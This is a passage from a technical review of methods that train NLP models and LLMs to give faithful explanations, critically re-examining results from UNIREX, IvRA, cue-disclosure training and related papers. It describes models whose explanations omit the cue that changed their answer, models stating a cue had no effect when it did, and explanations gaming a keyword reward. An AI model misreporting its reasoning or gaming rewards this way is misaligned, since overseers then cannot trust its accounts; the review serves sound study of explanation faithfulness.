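| Movies | 0.024 | 0.283 | 0.238 | 0.216 | 95.8 | 94.3 |
| CoS-E | 0.180 | 0.293 | 0.390 | 0.321 | 64.1 | 62.5 |
| MultiRC | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.322 | 0.165 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | 0.311 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.346 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

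All ten faithfulness scores improved, although some changes were smaller than the spread between runs. The task score fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Agreement with human marks changed by less than 1.5 points, as expected, since the extractor's training loss stayed the same. The rationales became more faithful mainly because the task model came to depend on them.

An experiment on SST suggests how far a model can adapt to the scores it is given. Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with fixed scores and trained the task model to be faithful to them. Completeness was 0.171 with random scores and 0.232 with human rationales. When they inverted the human rationales, ranking unmarked words first, completeness rose to 0.242 and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Sufficiency was much worse (0.357 against 0.249), but the model had apparently learned to depend on words that people consider irrelevant.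 Such training also makes the trick that Hsia and colleagues demonstrated more likely.

### What the 32.9% gain contains

Chan and colleagues report that their best version beats the strongest earlier methods by 32.9% on a composite score. They first rescale each measure as

(score − worst score) / (best score − worst score),

so the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They average the results within faithfulness, plausibility and task performance, then average those three numbers. The gain comes from dividing the shared-encoder version's mean of 0.820 by the 0.617 of A2R+P, a pipeline that also learns from human rationales and whose predictor sees only the selected tokens. The separate averages, calculated from their published results for the five datasets, look quite different.

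| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Task performance | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, shared encoder | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| UNIREX, separate, no faithfulness losses | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| A2R+P | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

A2R+P matches UNIREX on plausibility and beats it on faithfulness, so UNIREX's 32.9% gain comes entirely from task performance. A2R+P's faithfulness score is inflated, because such a pipeline has near-perfect sufficiency by design. Its accuracy on CoS-E is 20.9%, about the same as guessing among five options. UNIREX is clearly the more useful system, but its gain comes from avoiding the pipeline's loss of accuracy and isn't evidence that its explanations are better.

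The composite score also has hidden weights. One point of accuracy counts almost three times as much on SST as on CoS-E, because the best and worst methods differ by 16 points on SST and by 44 on CoS-E. Adding a very weak method to the comparison would change these weights.

In a user study, five people saw 50 SST sentences with highlighted words and guessed each model's prediction. They guessed correctly only 41.2% of the time for A2R+P, even though its highlights agreed closely with human highlights. For example, it labelled "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive, and all five people gave the match between its highlights and prediction the lowest rating. For UNIREX with separate encoders, they guessed correctly 83.6% of the time. But people who saw no highlights identified the correct label 92.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw human highlights,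 so it isn't clear that highlighting helped.

### Weights, few rationales and new tasks

Chan and colleagues tried only 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each weight and chose the combination with the best composite score on validation data. For both faithfulness losses, 0.5 usually worked best, but it was the lowest value they tried, so a lower weight might have worked better.

Completeness and sufficiency partly supported each other. On SST, the shared-encoder version's sufficiency score improved from 0.152 when trained only for sufficiency to 0.113 when trained for both (lower is better). Its completeness fell from 0.350 when trained only for completeness to 0.302 when trained for both, a loss within the spread between runs. Giving the extractor larger output layers made its rationales slightly more plausible but worsened sufficiency.

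UNIREX also needs few human rationales. Chan and colleagues measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect agreement with the human marks. Both versions scored around 0.75 with rationales for 0.5% of the SST training items (about 35 sentences), compared with 0.83 to 0.86 with all the rationales. Integrated Gradients, which rates tokens without learning from human marks, scored 0.50. Half of every training batch came from the annotated items, so each of the 35 sentences appeared nearly 200 times per pass through the data. SST is a favourable case because words such as "good" and "bad" recur in many reviews, but the results on CoS-E were similar.

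To test transfer, Chan and colleagues trained models on SST and applied them without further training to other reviews, hate speech, offensive posts and irony. They subtracted sufficiency from completeness, so higher values are better. For UNIREX with separate encoders, the difference was 0.151 on SST, 0.133 and 0.169 on two other sets of reviews, and about 0.05 on the three new tasks. For Integrated Gradients, it was always negative. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness carries over to new datasets and tasks. UNIREX's difference did stay positive, but it was about two-thirds smaller on the new tasks than on SST. The models also performed poorly on those tasks, with an F1 of about 10 on hate speech, so the rationales mostly explained the predictions of a sentiment classifier on tasks it wasn't trained for.

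### Training attention for several criteria

*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) uses the model's own attention as the explanation, without a separate extractor. A small module combines the attention across features, heads and layers into one weight per token. *IvRA* trains these weights for completeness and sufficiency with losses similar to UNIREX's, and adds two other criteria.

Simulatability measures how well a second model, the student, can predict the first model's outputs after learning from its explanations. The student trains on the first model's outputs and attention, then predicts outputs for new items without seeing their explanations. If it predicts 94 out of 100 correctly, simulatability is 0.94. Training adjusts the first model's attention to make the student more accurate after one learning step.

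Consistency is the dataset consistency of the 2020 diagnostic study, here turned into a training loss. For two inputs with attention *r*₁ and *r*₂, the loss is

KL(*r*₁, *r*₂) / (distance between the internal states + ε),

where KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much two distributions differ, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If KL is 0.4, the loss is about 0.8 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.1 at a distance of 4, so differences between similar inputs matter most.

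The main experiments used Electra, a relative of BERT, on film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs (SNLI) and question answering (SQuAD). Training for one criterion generally worked. On SNLI, simulatability was 0.939, compared with 0.825 for LIME, and completeness was 0.427, compared with 0.179. Xie and colleagues then trained with several losses at once, and every combination did worse on each criterion than a model trained for that criterion alone. Simulatability and sufficiency were the most compatible pair, while training for consistency harmed the other criteria most.

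The table shows the change in accuracy for some of the combinations, in percentage points.

| Criteria in training | IMDb | SNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Simulatability | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Completeness | −2.3 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Consistency | −7.8 | −6.5 | −10.4 |
| Completeness and sufficiency | −1.1 | −2.8 | −1.1 |
| All four | −3.6 | −2.7 | −6.8 |

The comparison with specialist models doesn't show that the criteria conflict, although Xie and colleagues infer that they do. A model trained for several goals can do worse than a specialist simply because each goal receives less of the training. Showing a conflict would require testing whether adding one criterion makes another worse than it was with no such training. The accuracy results look more like the effect of dividing the training among goals. Training for consistency alone reduced accuracy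 more than training for all four criteria together, and training for any pair reduced it by an amount between the reductions for its two members.

The consistency objective did a lot of damage, which seems to contradict the 2021 results, where data consistency was the best objective overall. However, Atanasova and colleagues compare a document with a masked copy of itself, so every sentence stays in the same place. Xie and colleagues compare different texts, and their loss, as written, matches the first token of one with the first token of the other. Two questions about the same musician may have important words in different positions, so the loss could push attention towards fixed positions regardless of content. That would explain the damage to accuracy and the other criteria, although Xie and colleagues attribute it to a lack of alignment between the consistency goal and the task.

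They also measured plausibility by comparing the explanations with human marks on Movies, using a score for which 0.5 is chance. Ordinary attention averaged over all layers scored 0.68. Training for simulatability raised this to 0.78, and training for consistency lowered it to 0.53. The two standard tests of faithfulness had opposite effects when used as training objectives, with sufficiency raising the score to 0.72 and completeness lowering it to 0.62.

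### Mapping the trade-off between accuracy and plausibility

Instead of settling on one set of weights, researchers can train many models and compare them. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, minimise

*w*₁ × classification loss + *w*₂ × rationale loss, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

Their rationale loss compares the human rationale with random selections of words from the same text. Suppose the model's raw score for the correct class is 2.0 on the human rationale and 0.5 on each of two random selections. After exponentiation, the human rationale makes up 0.69 of the total, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. The loss falls as the score for the human rationale rises relative to the scores for the random selections. LIME generates the explanations after training, so the objective changes the classifier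 but not the explanation technique.

An algorithm called NISE picks the weights so that the resulting models cover the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is at least as good on both losses and better on one. Weighted sums can miss such models. If model A has losses of 0 and 1, B has 1 and 0, and C has 0.6 and 0.6, all three are on the frontier. But for any weights that sum to 1, A or B has a weighted sum of at most 0.5, while C has 0.6, so no weights select C. Convex losses avoid this problem, which is why Resck and colleagues mostly trained only the final classification layer of their language models. Their curves therefore don't show what would happen if the whole network were trained.

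Resck and colleagues trained 30 models for each combination of classifier and dataset. The table compares one chosen model per combination with the version trained only to classify. HateXplain and TSE are collections of social media posts, labelled for hate speech and sentiment respectively, and TF-IDF is a classifier based on word counts. Changes in accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points. They reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better in every column.

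| Dataset | Model | *w*₁ | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | 0.29 | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | TF-IDF | 0.002 | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movies | DistilBERT | 0.12 | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Movies | BERT-Mini | 0.26 | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
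| Movies | TF-IDF | 0.09 | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| TSE | DistilBERT | 0.64 | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| TSE | BERT-Mini | 0.19 | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| TSE | TF-IDF | 0.42 | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Plausibility rose in all nine cases, usually by very little, and accuracy rose in five. Resck and colleagues chose these models by hand from the test results, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The larger gains in sufficiency are unsurprising, because training includes rationales on their own as inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier.

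Resck and colleagues argue that the trade-off is real because a model that is optimal for classification can't move towards the human rationales without leaving that optimum. This is true of the training loss but not necessarily of accuracy on new texts, because human rationales can discourage the model from learning accidental patterns. In their experiments on HateXplain, a classifier using word counts lost 9.35 points of accuracy and gained 6.96 points of plausibility, while on Movies the same kind of classifier improved on both.

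### The scale problem in current work

Recent classifiers still combine the objectives in a weighted sum. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* describes the usual form as a classification loss plus λ times an explanation loss. In SRA, a method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the explanation loss is the mean squared difference between the model's attention and the human rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes alternatives to this loss, including KL divergence.

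Changing the formula for an objective also changes its effective weight. Suppose a post has 20 words, people marked two of them, and the model attends to all 20 equally. If the human marks and the model's attention are each scaled to add up to 1, the mean squared difference is 0.0225 and the KL divergence is 3.32, almost 150 times as large. A weight that suits one formula will therefore rarely suit the other.

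*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) tests nine values of λ from 0.001 to 10, a far wider range than in UNIREX, and keeps the one with the best validation F1. This finds the best weight for classification, even if another weight would greatly improve the explanations while lowering F1 only slightly.

For models that write explanations, researchers often combine rewards instead of losses. *FaithLens* (2025), for example, trains a model to detect claims that a document doesn't support and to explain its verdicts. The reward combines the correctness of the prediction and the quality of the explanation. The training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several outputs for each input. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

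If researchers add up the rewards before normalising them, they lose information. Suppose one output scores 0 and another scores 1 for its answer. These normalise to −1 and +1. If the second output also scores 1 for its explanation, the values are still −1 and +1, so achieving both goals counts no more than achieving one. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives −2 and +2 in the second case. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

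Separate normalisation also helps when rewards have different scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward for agreement among a model's answers, which lies between 0 and 1, with a reward for the model's certainty, whose scale depends on the model's vocabulary size. Without separate normalisation, the certainty reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy was lower. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead removes the effect of scale from the denominator but leaves the total reward in the numerator unchanged, so a reward with a large scale can still dominate the ranking of the outputs.

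Someone still has to decide how much an explanation should count. *Two is better than one*, for example, normalises its two rewards and then multiplies each by a chosen weight. Giving a reward more weight can also strengthen the wrong property. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that reward models, which are trained to score outputs, can prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones.

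### When do the goals conflict?

Of the objectives, completeness most clearly conflicts with accuracy. An accurate model benefits from using every piece of evidence, so that it can still answer if one piece is missing. Completeness requires the model to become less sure when the rationale is removed. If its rationale contains only one of the two sentences about Joan Crawford's marriages, training for completeness pushes it to ignore the other. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, training for completeness lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, while training for sufficiency lowered it by only 0.5. The conflict should be smaller if the rationale is allowed to include all the evidence.

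Whether plausibility conflicts with faithfulness depends on what people marked as the rationale and how faithfulness is tested. If the human rationale contains enough evidence for the answer, a model can learn to answer from it, and plausibility and sufficiency can improve together, as they mostly did for Resck and colleagues. But improving one doesn't automatically improve the other. Kamp and colleagues found no apparent relation between the sufficiency of human rationales and how well models learn to identify the words in them.

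Separate encoders can keep the objectives from competing for the same parameters. In UNIREX, they allowed high plausibility with only a small loss of accuracy, which arose because the model still had to change its behaviour to make the rationales faithful. No single set of weights works in every case. Resck and colleagues selected classification weights ranging from 0.002 to 0.64, and for the same word-count classifier they selected 0.002 for hate speech and 0.42 for sentiment.

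## Can written explanations be trained to name what drove the answer?

The faithfulness objectives described so far delete part of the input, so they only work if the rationale consists of input text. Suppose a model explains the Bernardo item in its own words and writes that the visitor is called Flynn, so his last name can't be Smith. To test this explanation by deletion, someone would first have to decide which input sentences it refers to. Some explanations also rely on a reasoning step that can't be deleted because it isn't in the input. If a model writes that three divorces and one widowhood make four marriages, for example, the addition isn't in the article.

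In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues contradict the explanation instead of masking, then check whether the prediction changes. In Bernardo's case, one might tell the model that the visitor isn't called Flynn. But the contradiction also gives the model new information, so its answer could change even if the surname had played no part in the original one.

A counterfactual test changes the question instead. Researchers insert a cue, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

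### How the cue test works

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with a man called Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, a model answers that he wants to be helpful. The researchers then add one word to say that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and suppose that the model now answers that he wants to take credit. The added word is the only difference between the two questions, so it caused the change in the answer. A faithful explanation should therefore mention the secrecy, and one that still describes Jordan as a generous colleague omits the cause.

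There are four possible results:

| Did the cue change the answer? | Does the explanation mention it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Yes | No | Omits a cause |
| No | Yes | Mentions something that had no effect |
| No | No | Faithful |

Atanasova and colleagues introduced tests of this kind for written explanations in 2023, but they counted only the items where the cue changed the answer, so a model could pass by mentioning every word of the question. Siegel and colleagues later used a score called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether the cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Both variables are yes-or-no, and the score counts all four combinations.

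For example, suppose the cue changed the answer to 50 of 100 questions. If the model mentions the cue in 40 of those 50 explanations and in 10 of the other 50, the score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50), or 0.6. A score of 1 means the model mentions the cue exactly when the cue changed the answer, and 0 means the mentions are unrelated to the cue's influence.

The test only covers the inserted cue. An explanation could be wrong about everything else that affected the answer and still get the same score.

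### Two earlier training methods

Researchers had trained models for related goals before anyone used this test as a reward. Cheah and colleagues describe two such methods. One is FRODO, proposed by Paul and colleagues in 2024, which has one module that writes the reasoning and another that answers from it. The first module learns from pairs of reasoning texts to prefer valid reasoning over reasoning with deliberate errors or irrelevant content. The second is trained with a loss that makes its answer depend on the reasoning it receives. FRODO therefore addresses whether the model uses its reasoning, whereas the cue test checks whether an explanation reports what influenced the answer.

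MARIO, proposed by Ramnath and colleagues in 2023, gives a rationale a higher reward if it makes a separate judge model more likely to predict the correct label. Cheah and colleagues object that this favours persuasive arguments for the right answer, regardless of what led the model to it. If a model answers correctly because a user suggested the answer, a rationale that mentions the suggestion might receive a lower reward than a good argument about the subject.

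### Rewarding a mention only when the cue mattered

Cheah and colleagues therefore reward an explanation for matching the model's behaviour. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions a cue that changed the answer or omits a cue that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the confidence rewards, it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It also has a different purpose from consistency training, which is meant to stop cues from affecting the answer.

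The method has four steps:

1. The researchers record the model's answers to each question with and without the cue.
2. They give the model the question with the cue, followed by its answer, and it writes 16 explanations.
3. A program searches each explanation for the cue and assigns the reward.
4. GRPO makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

They used two kinds of cue. One is a single word inserted into the question, such as "robustly" in a question about a bicycle tied to a street sign. A program picks a grammatical place for the word, and a language model selects the most natural of several versions. The other is a statement by the user that he, a friend, a family member, a colleague, a teacher or people in general favour a wrong answer.

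Most cues leave the answer unchanged, which would make the reward easy to exploit. If only 10 of 100 cues had an effect, a model that never mentioned the cue would get an average reward of 0.9. Cheah and colleagues therefore selected questions so that the cue changed the answer in half of them. A model then averages 0.5 whether it always mentions the cue or never does. The researchers had to select questions separately for each model, because a word that changes one model's answer may not affect another's.

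They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 6,000 questions from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Each run took about 60 hours on one graphics card. They kept two other datasets for testing: ComVE, about common sense, and StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps.

### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Before using rewards, Cheah and colleagues checked whether a model can learn to recognise which cues affect it. They used supervised training with a simple target, "Yes" if the cue had changed the model's answer and "No" if it hadn't. On new questions from the familiar datasets, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the true influence rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for inserted words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. On the other datasets, it reached only 0.115 and 0.132. (The published figures for Llama contradict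 one another.)

When asked directly, these models could often identify that a cue had changed their answer, but they didn't mention the cue when explaining that answer. Many wrote that the word had not affected their decision. The supervised training only covered answering direct questions about a cue, which is a different task from mentioning it unprompted in an explanation.

Training with the reward worked much better for disclosure. The table gives Phi-CCT scores on new questions, with 95% intervals of ±0.03 to ±0.07.

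| Model | Cues in training | Inserted words: familiar datasets | Inserted words: new datasets | Opinions: familiar datasets | Opinions: new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No training | 0.048 | −0.073 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Llama | Inserted words | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Llama | Opinions | 0.178 | 0.108 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen | No training | 0.210 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
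| Qwen | Inserted words | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.138 |
| Qwen | Opinions | 0.208 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

On familiar datasets, both models learned to disclose the kind of cue they had trained on. With balanced data, a score of 0.664 means that whether a cue influenced the answer matches whether the explanation mentioned it on at most 83% of questions, compared with about 52% before training. In their text, Cheah and colleagues attribute the scores of 0.664 and 0.607 to supervised detection training, but their detailed results list both under disclosure.

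The paper's description of the transfer to new datasets as consistent is true only for opinions, where Qwen even scored higher on the new datasets than on the familiar ones. After training on inserted words, both models scored below 0.1 on new datasets, and Qwen did hardly better than without training.

There was little transfer between kinds of cue. The clearest transfer was in Llama, whose score for inserted words rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. Cheah and colleagues report this transfer as going the other way, from inserted words to opinions, and suggest that the model learned a general rule about disclosing influences. They reason that random words are too varied for a model to memorise a fixed response. But in their table, training on inserted words left Llama's score for opinions at 0.057, which doesn't support this explanation.

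### A shortcut for disclosing opinions

The model may get good results for opinions by following a simple rule of mentioning the colleague whenever its answer matches his suggestion. It can follow this rule because both answers are in its prompt when it writes the explanation. The opinions always favour a wrong option, so when the model picks that option, the opinion will often be the reason. The rule gives the wrong explanation when the model would have made the same mistake without the opinion.

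Two of the published examples fit the rule. In one, a colleague suggests C, Qwen answers C, and the opinion changed its answer. In the other, a colleague suggests B, the model answers A, and the opinion had no effect. The model can't use such a rule for inserted words because they don't point to any option, which could explain why it didn't learn to disclose them on new datasets. Even if the model only learned the rule, readers could still use its explanations to spot many biased answers, but the explanations wouldn't be evidence that the model can observe its own decision process. Cheah and colleagues don't compare their models with this rule.

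An explanation can also mention the colleague's opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. In the first example, the question is whether a cyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike. Without the opinion, Qwen answers no. With it, Qwen answers that one can't tell, and the trained version explains that the text gives no information about repairs, then adds that the colleague's answer is correct. This explanation earns the full reward, although a reader would conclude that Qwen had worked out the answer itself and merely agreed with the colleague.

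In a worse example, one option in a question about a man called Remy is to give directions in an organised fashion. When the researchers insert the word "tutorially" into that option, the model switches to the option of making sure the directions are accurate. A version trained on inserted words then explains that Remy would give directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation contradicts the model's answer but earns a reward of 1 because it contains the inserted word.

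### What the reward leaves unmeasured

The influence labels go out of date during training. Cheah et al. compute them once, from the original model, but each update can change which cues affect the answer. A colleague's opinion that changed the original model's answer might have no effect on the trained model, which would still earn a reward for mentioning it.

They also describe the final test in two ways. In one place they write that it uses the trained model's current answers, and in another that it uses the original model's. If the second description is correct, a high score means that the trained model discloses what influenced the original model. The published examples fit the second description, because the trained models all explain the same answers as the original.

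Both models wrote shorter explanations after training, especially when they didn't mention the cue. A short explanation is less likely to lose the reward by accidentally mentioning an irrelevant word, but it may also leave out things a reader would want to know. Cheah and colleagues also checked for copying and found no significant increase in the share of words taken from the prompt.

They did not measure how the training affected accuracy on the questions. Accuracy could change even though the reward applies only to the explanation, because the same parameters also produce the answers. They also did not ask people to rate the explanations. The program that looks for mentions of the inserted word recognises its different forms but can miss synonyms, so the scores may understate how faithful some explanations are.

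### Constructing the target explanations in advance

Cheah and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because what counts as a faithful explanation depends on the model, so there are no correct explanations to imitate. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) avoids this problem by deriving the targets from the model's own behaviour. It limits the explanations to one word, which makes deletion possible again.

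To find the most influential word in a text, they use occlusion, with a redaction marker in place of each word in turn. The word whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted label the most becomes the basis of three kinds of explanation. If a model labels "I hate waking up early" negative and the highest-scoring word is "hate", the targets are:

- List: the word "hate".
- Redact: the sentence with a redaction marker in place of "hate".
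- Edit: a sentence that should get the other label, such as "I love waking up early".

They call these targets pseudo-faithful, because the most influential word may still not decide the label. They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2. Each run used 50,000 constructed explanations of one kind for one task, plus 10,000 of Tulu-2's original training examples to keep it from forgetting other skills. An explanation counts as faithful if the label changes when the researchers edit the text as the explanation indicates. The table gives the percentage of one-word explanations that were faithful for tweets labelled by sentiment, sentence pairs (SNLI) and news articles labelled by topic (AGNews).

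| Kind | Task | 7B: before | 7B: after | 13B: before | 13B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Tweets | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| List | SNLI | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| List | AGNews | 24.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |
| Redact | Tweets | 10.2 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Redact | SNLI | 24.4 | 35.5 | 31.7 | 30.6 |
| Redact | AGNews | 23.7 | 32.3 | 14.9 | 26.5 |
| Edit | Tweets | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 59.5 |
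| Edit | SNLI | 7.6 | 17.0 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| Edit | AGNews | 8.7 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 41.7 |

Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations mostly did not improve it, so the gains came from the explanations.

Most of the scores are still low, but the scores for tweets are limited because there is often no single word whose deletion would change the label. Deleting the word named in the constructed explanations changed the label for only 34.2% of tweets with the 7B model and 30.4% with the 13B model. There are only two labels, so if removing the most influential word doesn't change the label, removing any other single word won't either. The trained models' scores of 30.0% and 25.5% for listing a word are therefore quite close to the maximum.

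### How far the gains generalised

Doi and colleagues next let the models use any number of words. On tweets, the 13B model's score for listing words rose from 23.4% to 43.5% after training, though its training had used only one-word explanations. A model can raise this score by listing more words, since deleting half a tweet is more likely to change its label than deleting one word. When the researchers compared explanations of the same length, only the scores for listing words improved consistently.

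Transfer to other tasks also depended on the kind of explanation. After the 13B model was trained to list words in tweets, its score rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AGNews. Models trained to redact or edit text had difficulty with unfamiliar tasks.

Training on one kind of explanation often improved the others. On tweets, a model trained to list the decisive word also became better at redacting it and at editing the text to change the label. All three require the model to find the same word, which makes the improvement less surprising. The model still appears to adapt to each task. After training on tweets, its faithful explanations often contained words like "not" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news.

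Doi and colleagues write that accuracy didn't drop significantly, but their table appears to show large losses for models trained to list words. On AGNews, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. On SNLI, it fell for both models with all three kinds of explanation, at worst from 81.4% to 65.3%. On tweets, accuracy mostly rose.

The losses also make the faithfulness results harder to interpret. If training lowers a model's confidence in its labels, small edits will change them more often, and measured faithfulness will rise even if the model picks the same words as before. Testing the old explanations on the new model would separate the effect of better explanations from that of less stable labels.

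### Information in the hidden states

Another approach is to train the internal activations that accompany an explanation instead of its words. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, do this with programmatic verifiers, which are programs that compute a correct label, such as a proof checker or a Go engine. The model's output has two parts, a rationale in ordinary language and a short claim that the verifier can check. A linear classifier, called the consistency head, takes the average of the hidden states over the rationale and predicts the verifier's label. The training loss is

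*L* = *L*_text + λ₁ *L*_claim + λ₂ *L*_consistency.

*L*_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word, *L*_claim trains the short claim, and *L*_consistency is the error of the consistency head. The hope is that the rationale will express the right information if the hidden states contain it.

In the main example, the input is a piece of code and the model makes 12 claims about it, such as its running time and the type of algorithm. With the consistency loss, the head decoded the verifier's labels with an average accuracy of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without it. The largest gains were on detailed claims. Accuracy for the type of algorithm rose from 13.4% to 99.0%, whereas accuracy for whether the code changes its input was already 77.4% without the loss.

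But the explanations described other programs. For selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item and puts it in place, the model's short claims correctly gave a running time of O(*n*²), meaning that it grows with the square of the list's length. The prose next to them read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave O(*n*). The prose gave the right running time in about 18% of the examples that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

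As in BERT, the hidden states over the words "sum of a list" can carry information from the preceding code even when those words are wrong. The consistency loss only requires this information to be present, so the head can succeed regardless of the explanation's content.

Ananthula and Kumarappan raised the loss's weight, λ₂, from 1 to 10,000, but neither the decoding accuracy nor the quality of the prose changed. The head reached perfect accuracy in the first pass through the data, which left its loss so close to zero that the extra weight had no effect. A pretrained GPT-2 model did no better than the same network trained from scratch.

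This result is narrow because the models were deliberately trained on explanations that didn't match the code, so *L*_text rewarded descriptions of the wrong algorithm. The experiment shows that accurate hidden states can't correct bad training text, but it leaves open whether the consistency loss would make explanations more accurate if the training explanations matched the code.

Their experiment with a proof checker shows that the head's accuracy can reveal little about a decision. They paired a valid proof with a rationale that described it as incomplete, and an invalid proof with a rationale that described it as valid. The head trained on rationales matched the rationale's verdict every time and the proof's actual validity only 1% of the time. It had learned to decode the rationale's verdict, even when that verdict was wrong.

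In a simpler artificial task, they found evidence that the consistency loss can make the model's claim depend on the rationale's hidden states. They copied the hidden states of one rationale into a run with a different rationale, early enough for the network to process them further. The claim then followed the copied states in 73% to 89% of cases for models trained with the loss, and in 31% for models trained without it. However, readers see only the rationale's words, not its hidden states.

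Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the training signal has to apply to the generated text, and they propose reinforcement learning with rewards from the verifier. Cheah and colleagues do reward the generated text, but their reward checks only for one word or phrase. A verifier could check whether the prose gives the right running time, but a true statement about the code would not show why the model gave its answer.

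### Restricting what the explanation can name

One can restrict the words an explanation uses instead of training it to be faithful. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a system that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. The system's explanations name action units, which are standard codes for facial muscle movements, such as AU12 for pulling up the corners of the lips.

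The system first uses an image network to give each action unit *k* a value *z*ₖ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be present. A second component then predicts the emotion from these values. Finally, a small language model writes an explanation such as "the face shows AU6 and AU12, which are characteristic of happiness".

Huynh and colleagues test the explanation by setting the value of one facial action unit to zero and checking whether the text still names that unit. A language model trained only to name the active units left out the removed unit just 6% of the time. It had learned which units usually appear together and with which emotion, so it could write a convincing list without using the values for that face.

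They then added a restriction. Before the language model chooses its next word, the system adds

β × min(*z*ₖ − 0.5, 0)

to the score of each action unit's name. If *z*ₖ is 0.9, the addition is zero and nothing changes. If *z*ₖ is 0 and β is, say, 20, the score falls by 10, which divides the odds of naming that unit by about 22,000. With this restriction, the explanation dropped a removed unit 62% of the time. Huynh and colleagues attribute most of the gap to units that the text hadn't named in the first place, since a name that was never there can't disappear. In the opposite test, they removed a unit that should be irrelevant to the emotion, and the relevant units stayed in the text 64% of the time.

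For comparison, Huynh and colleagues gave an ordinary language model, with no special training or restriction, a written list of the active units and asked it for the emotion. They then removed units from the list and checked whether the prediction changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The model scored 57% and 72% respectively. The restricted system's test was different because it checked for changes in the explanation, not the prediction, but that system has no clear advantage in these figures. Huynh and colleagues accept this and argue that the restricted system's benefit is the guaranteed link between the detected units and the text.

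The guarantee is weaker than they suggest, because the restriction prevents the text from naming absent units but not from naming units that were present and had no influence on the prediction. One of their typical explanations names AU26, AU12 and AU24 as characteristic of happiness, while the standard description of emotions they use elsewhere lists AU6 and AU12.

A separate loss is meant to control which action units influence the prediction. It uses a graph of which units should affect which emotion, and penalises the system if removing a relevant unit changes its prediction too little or removing an irrelevant one changes it at all. For pain, the researchers took the graph from an established pain scale. The overlap between the units the system relied on and those in the scale rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while the system's AUROC for detecting pain fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

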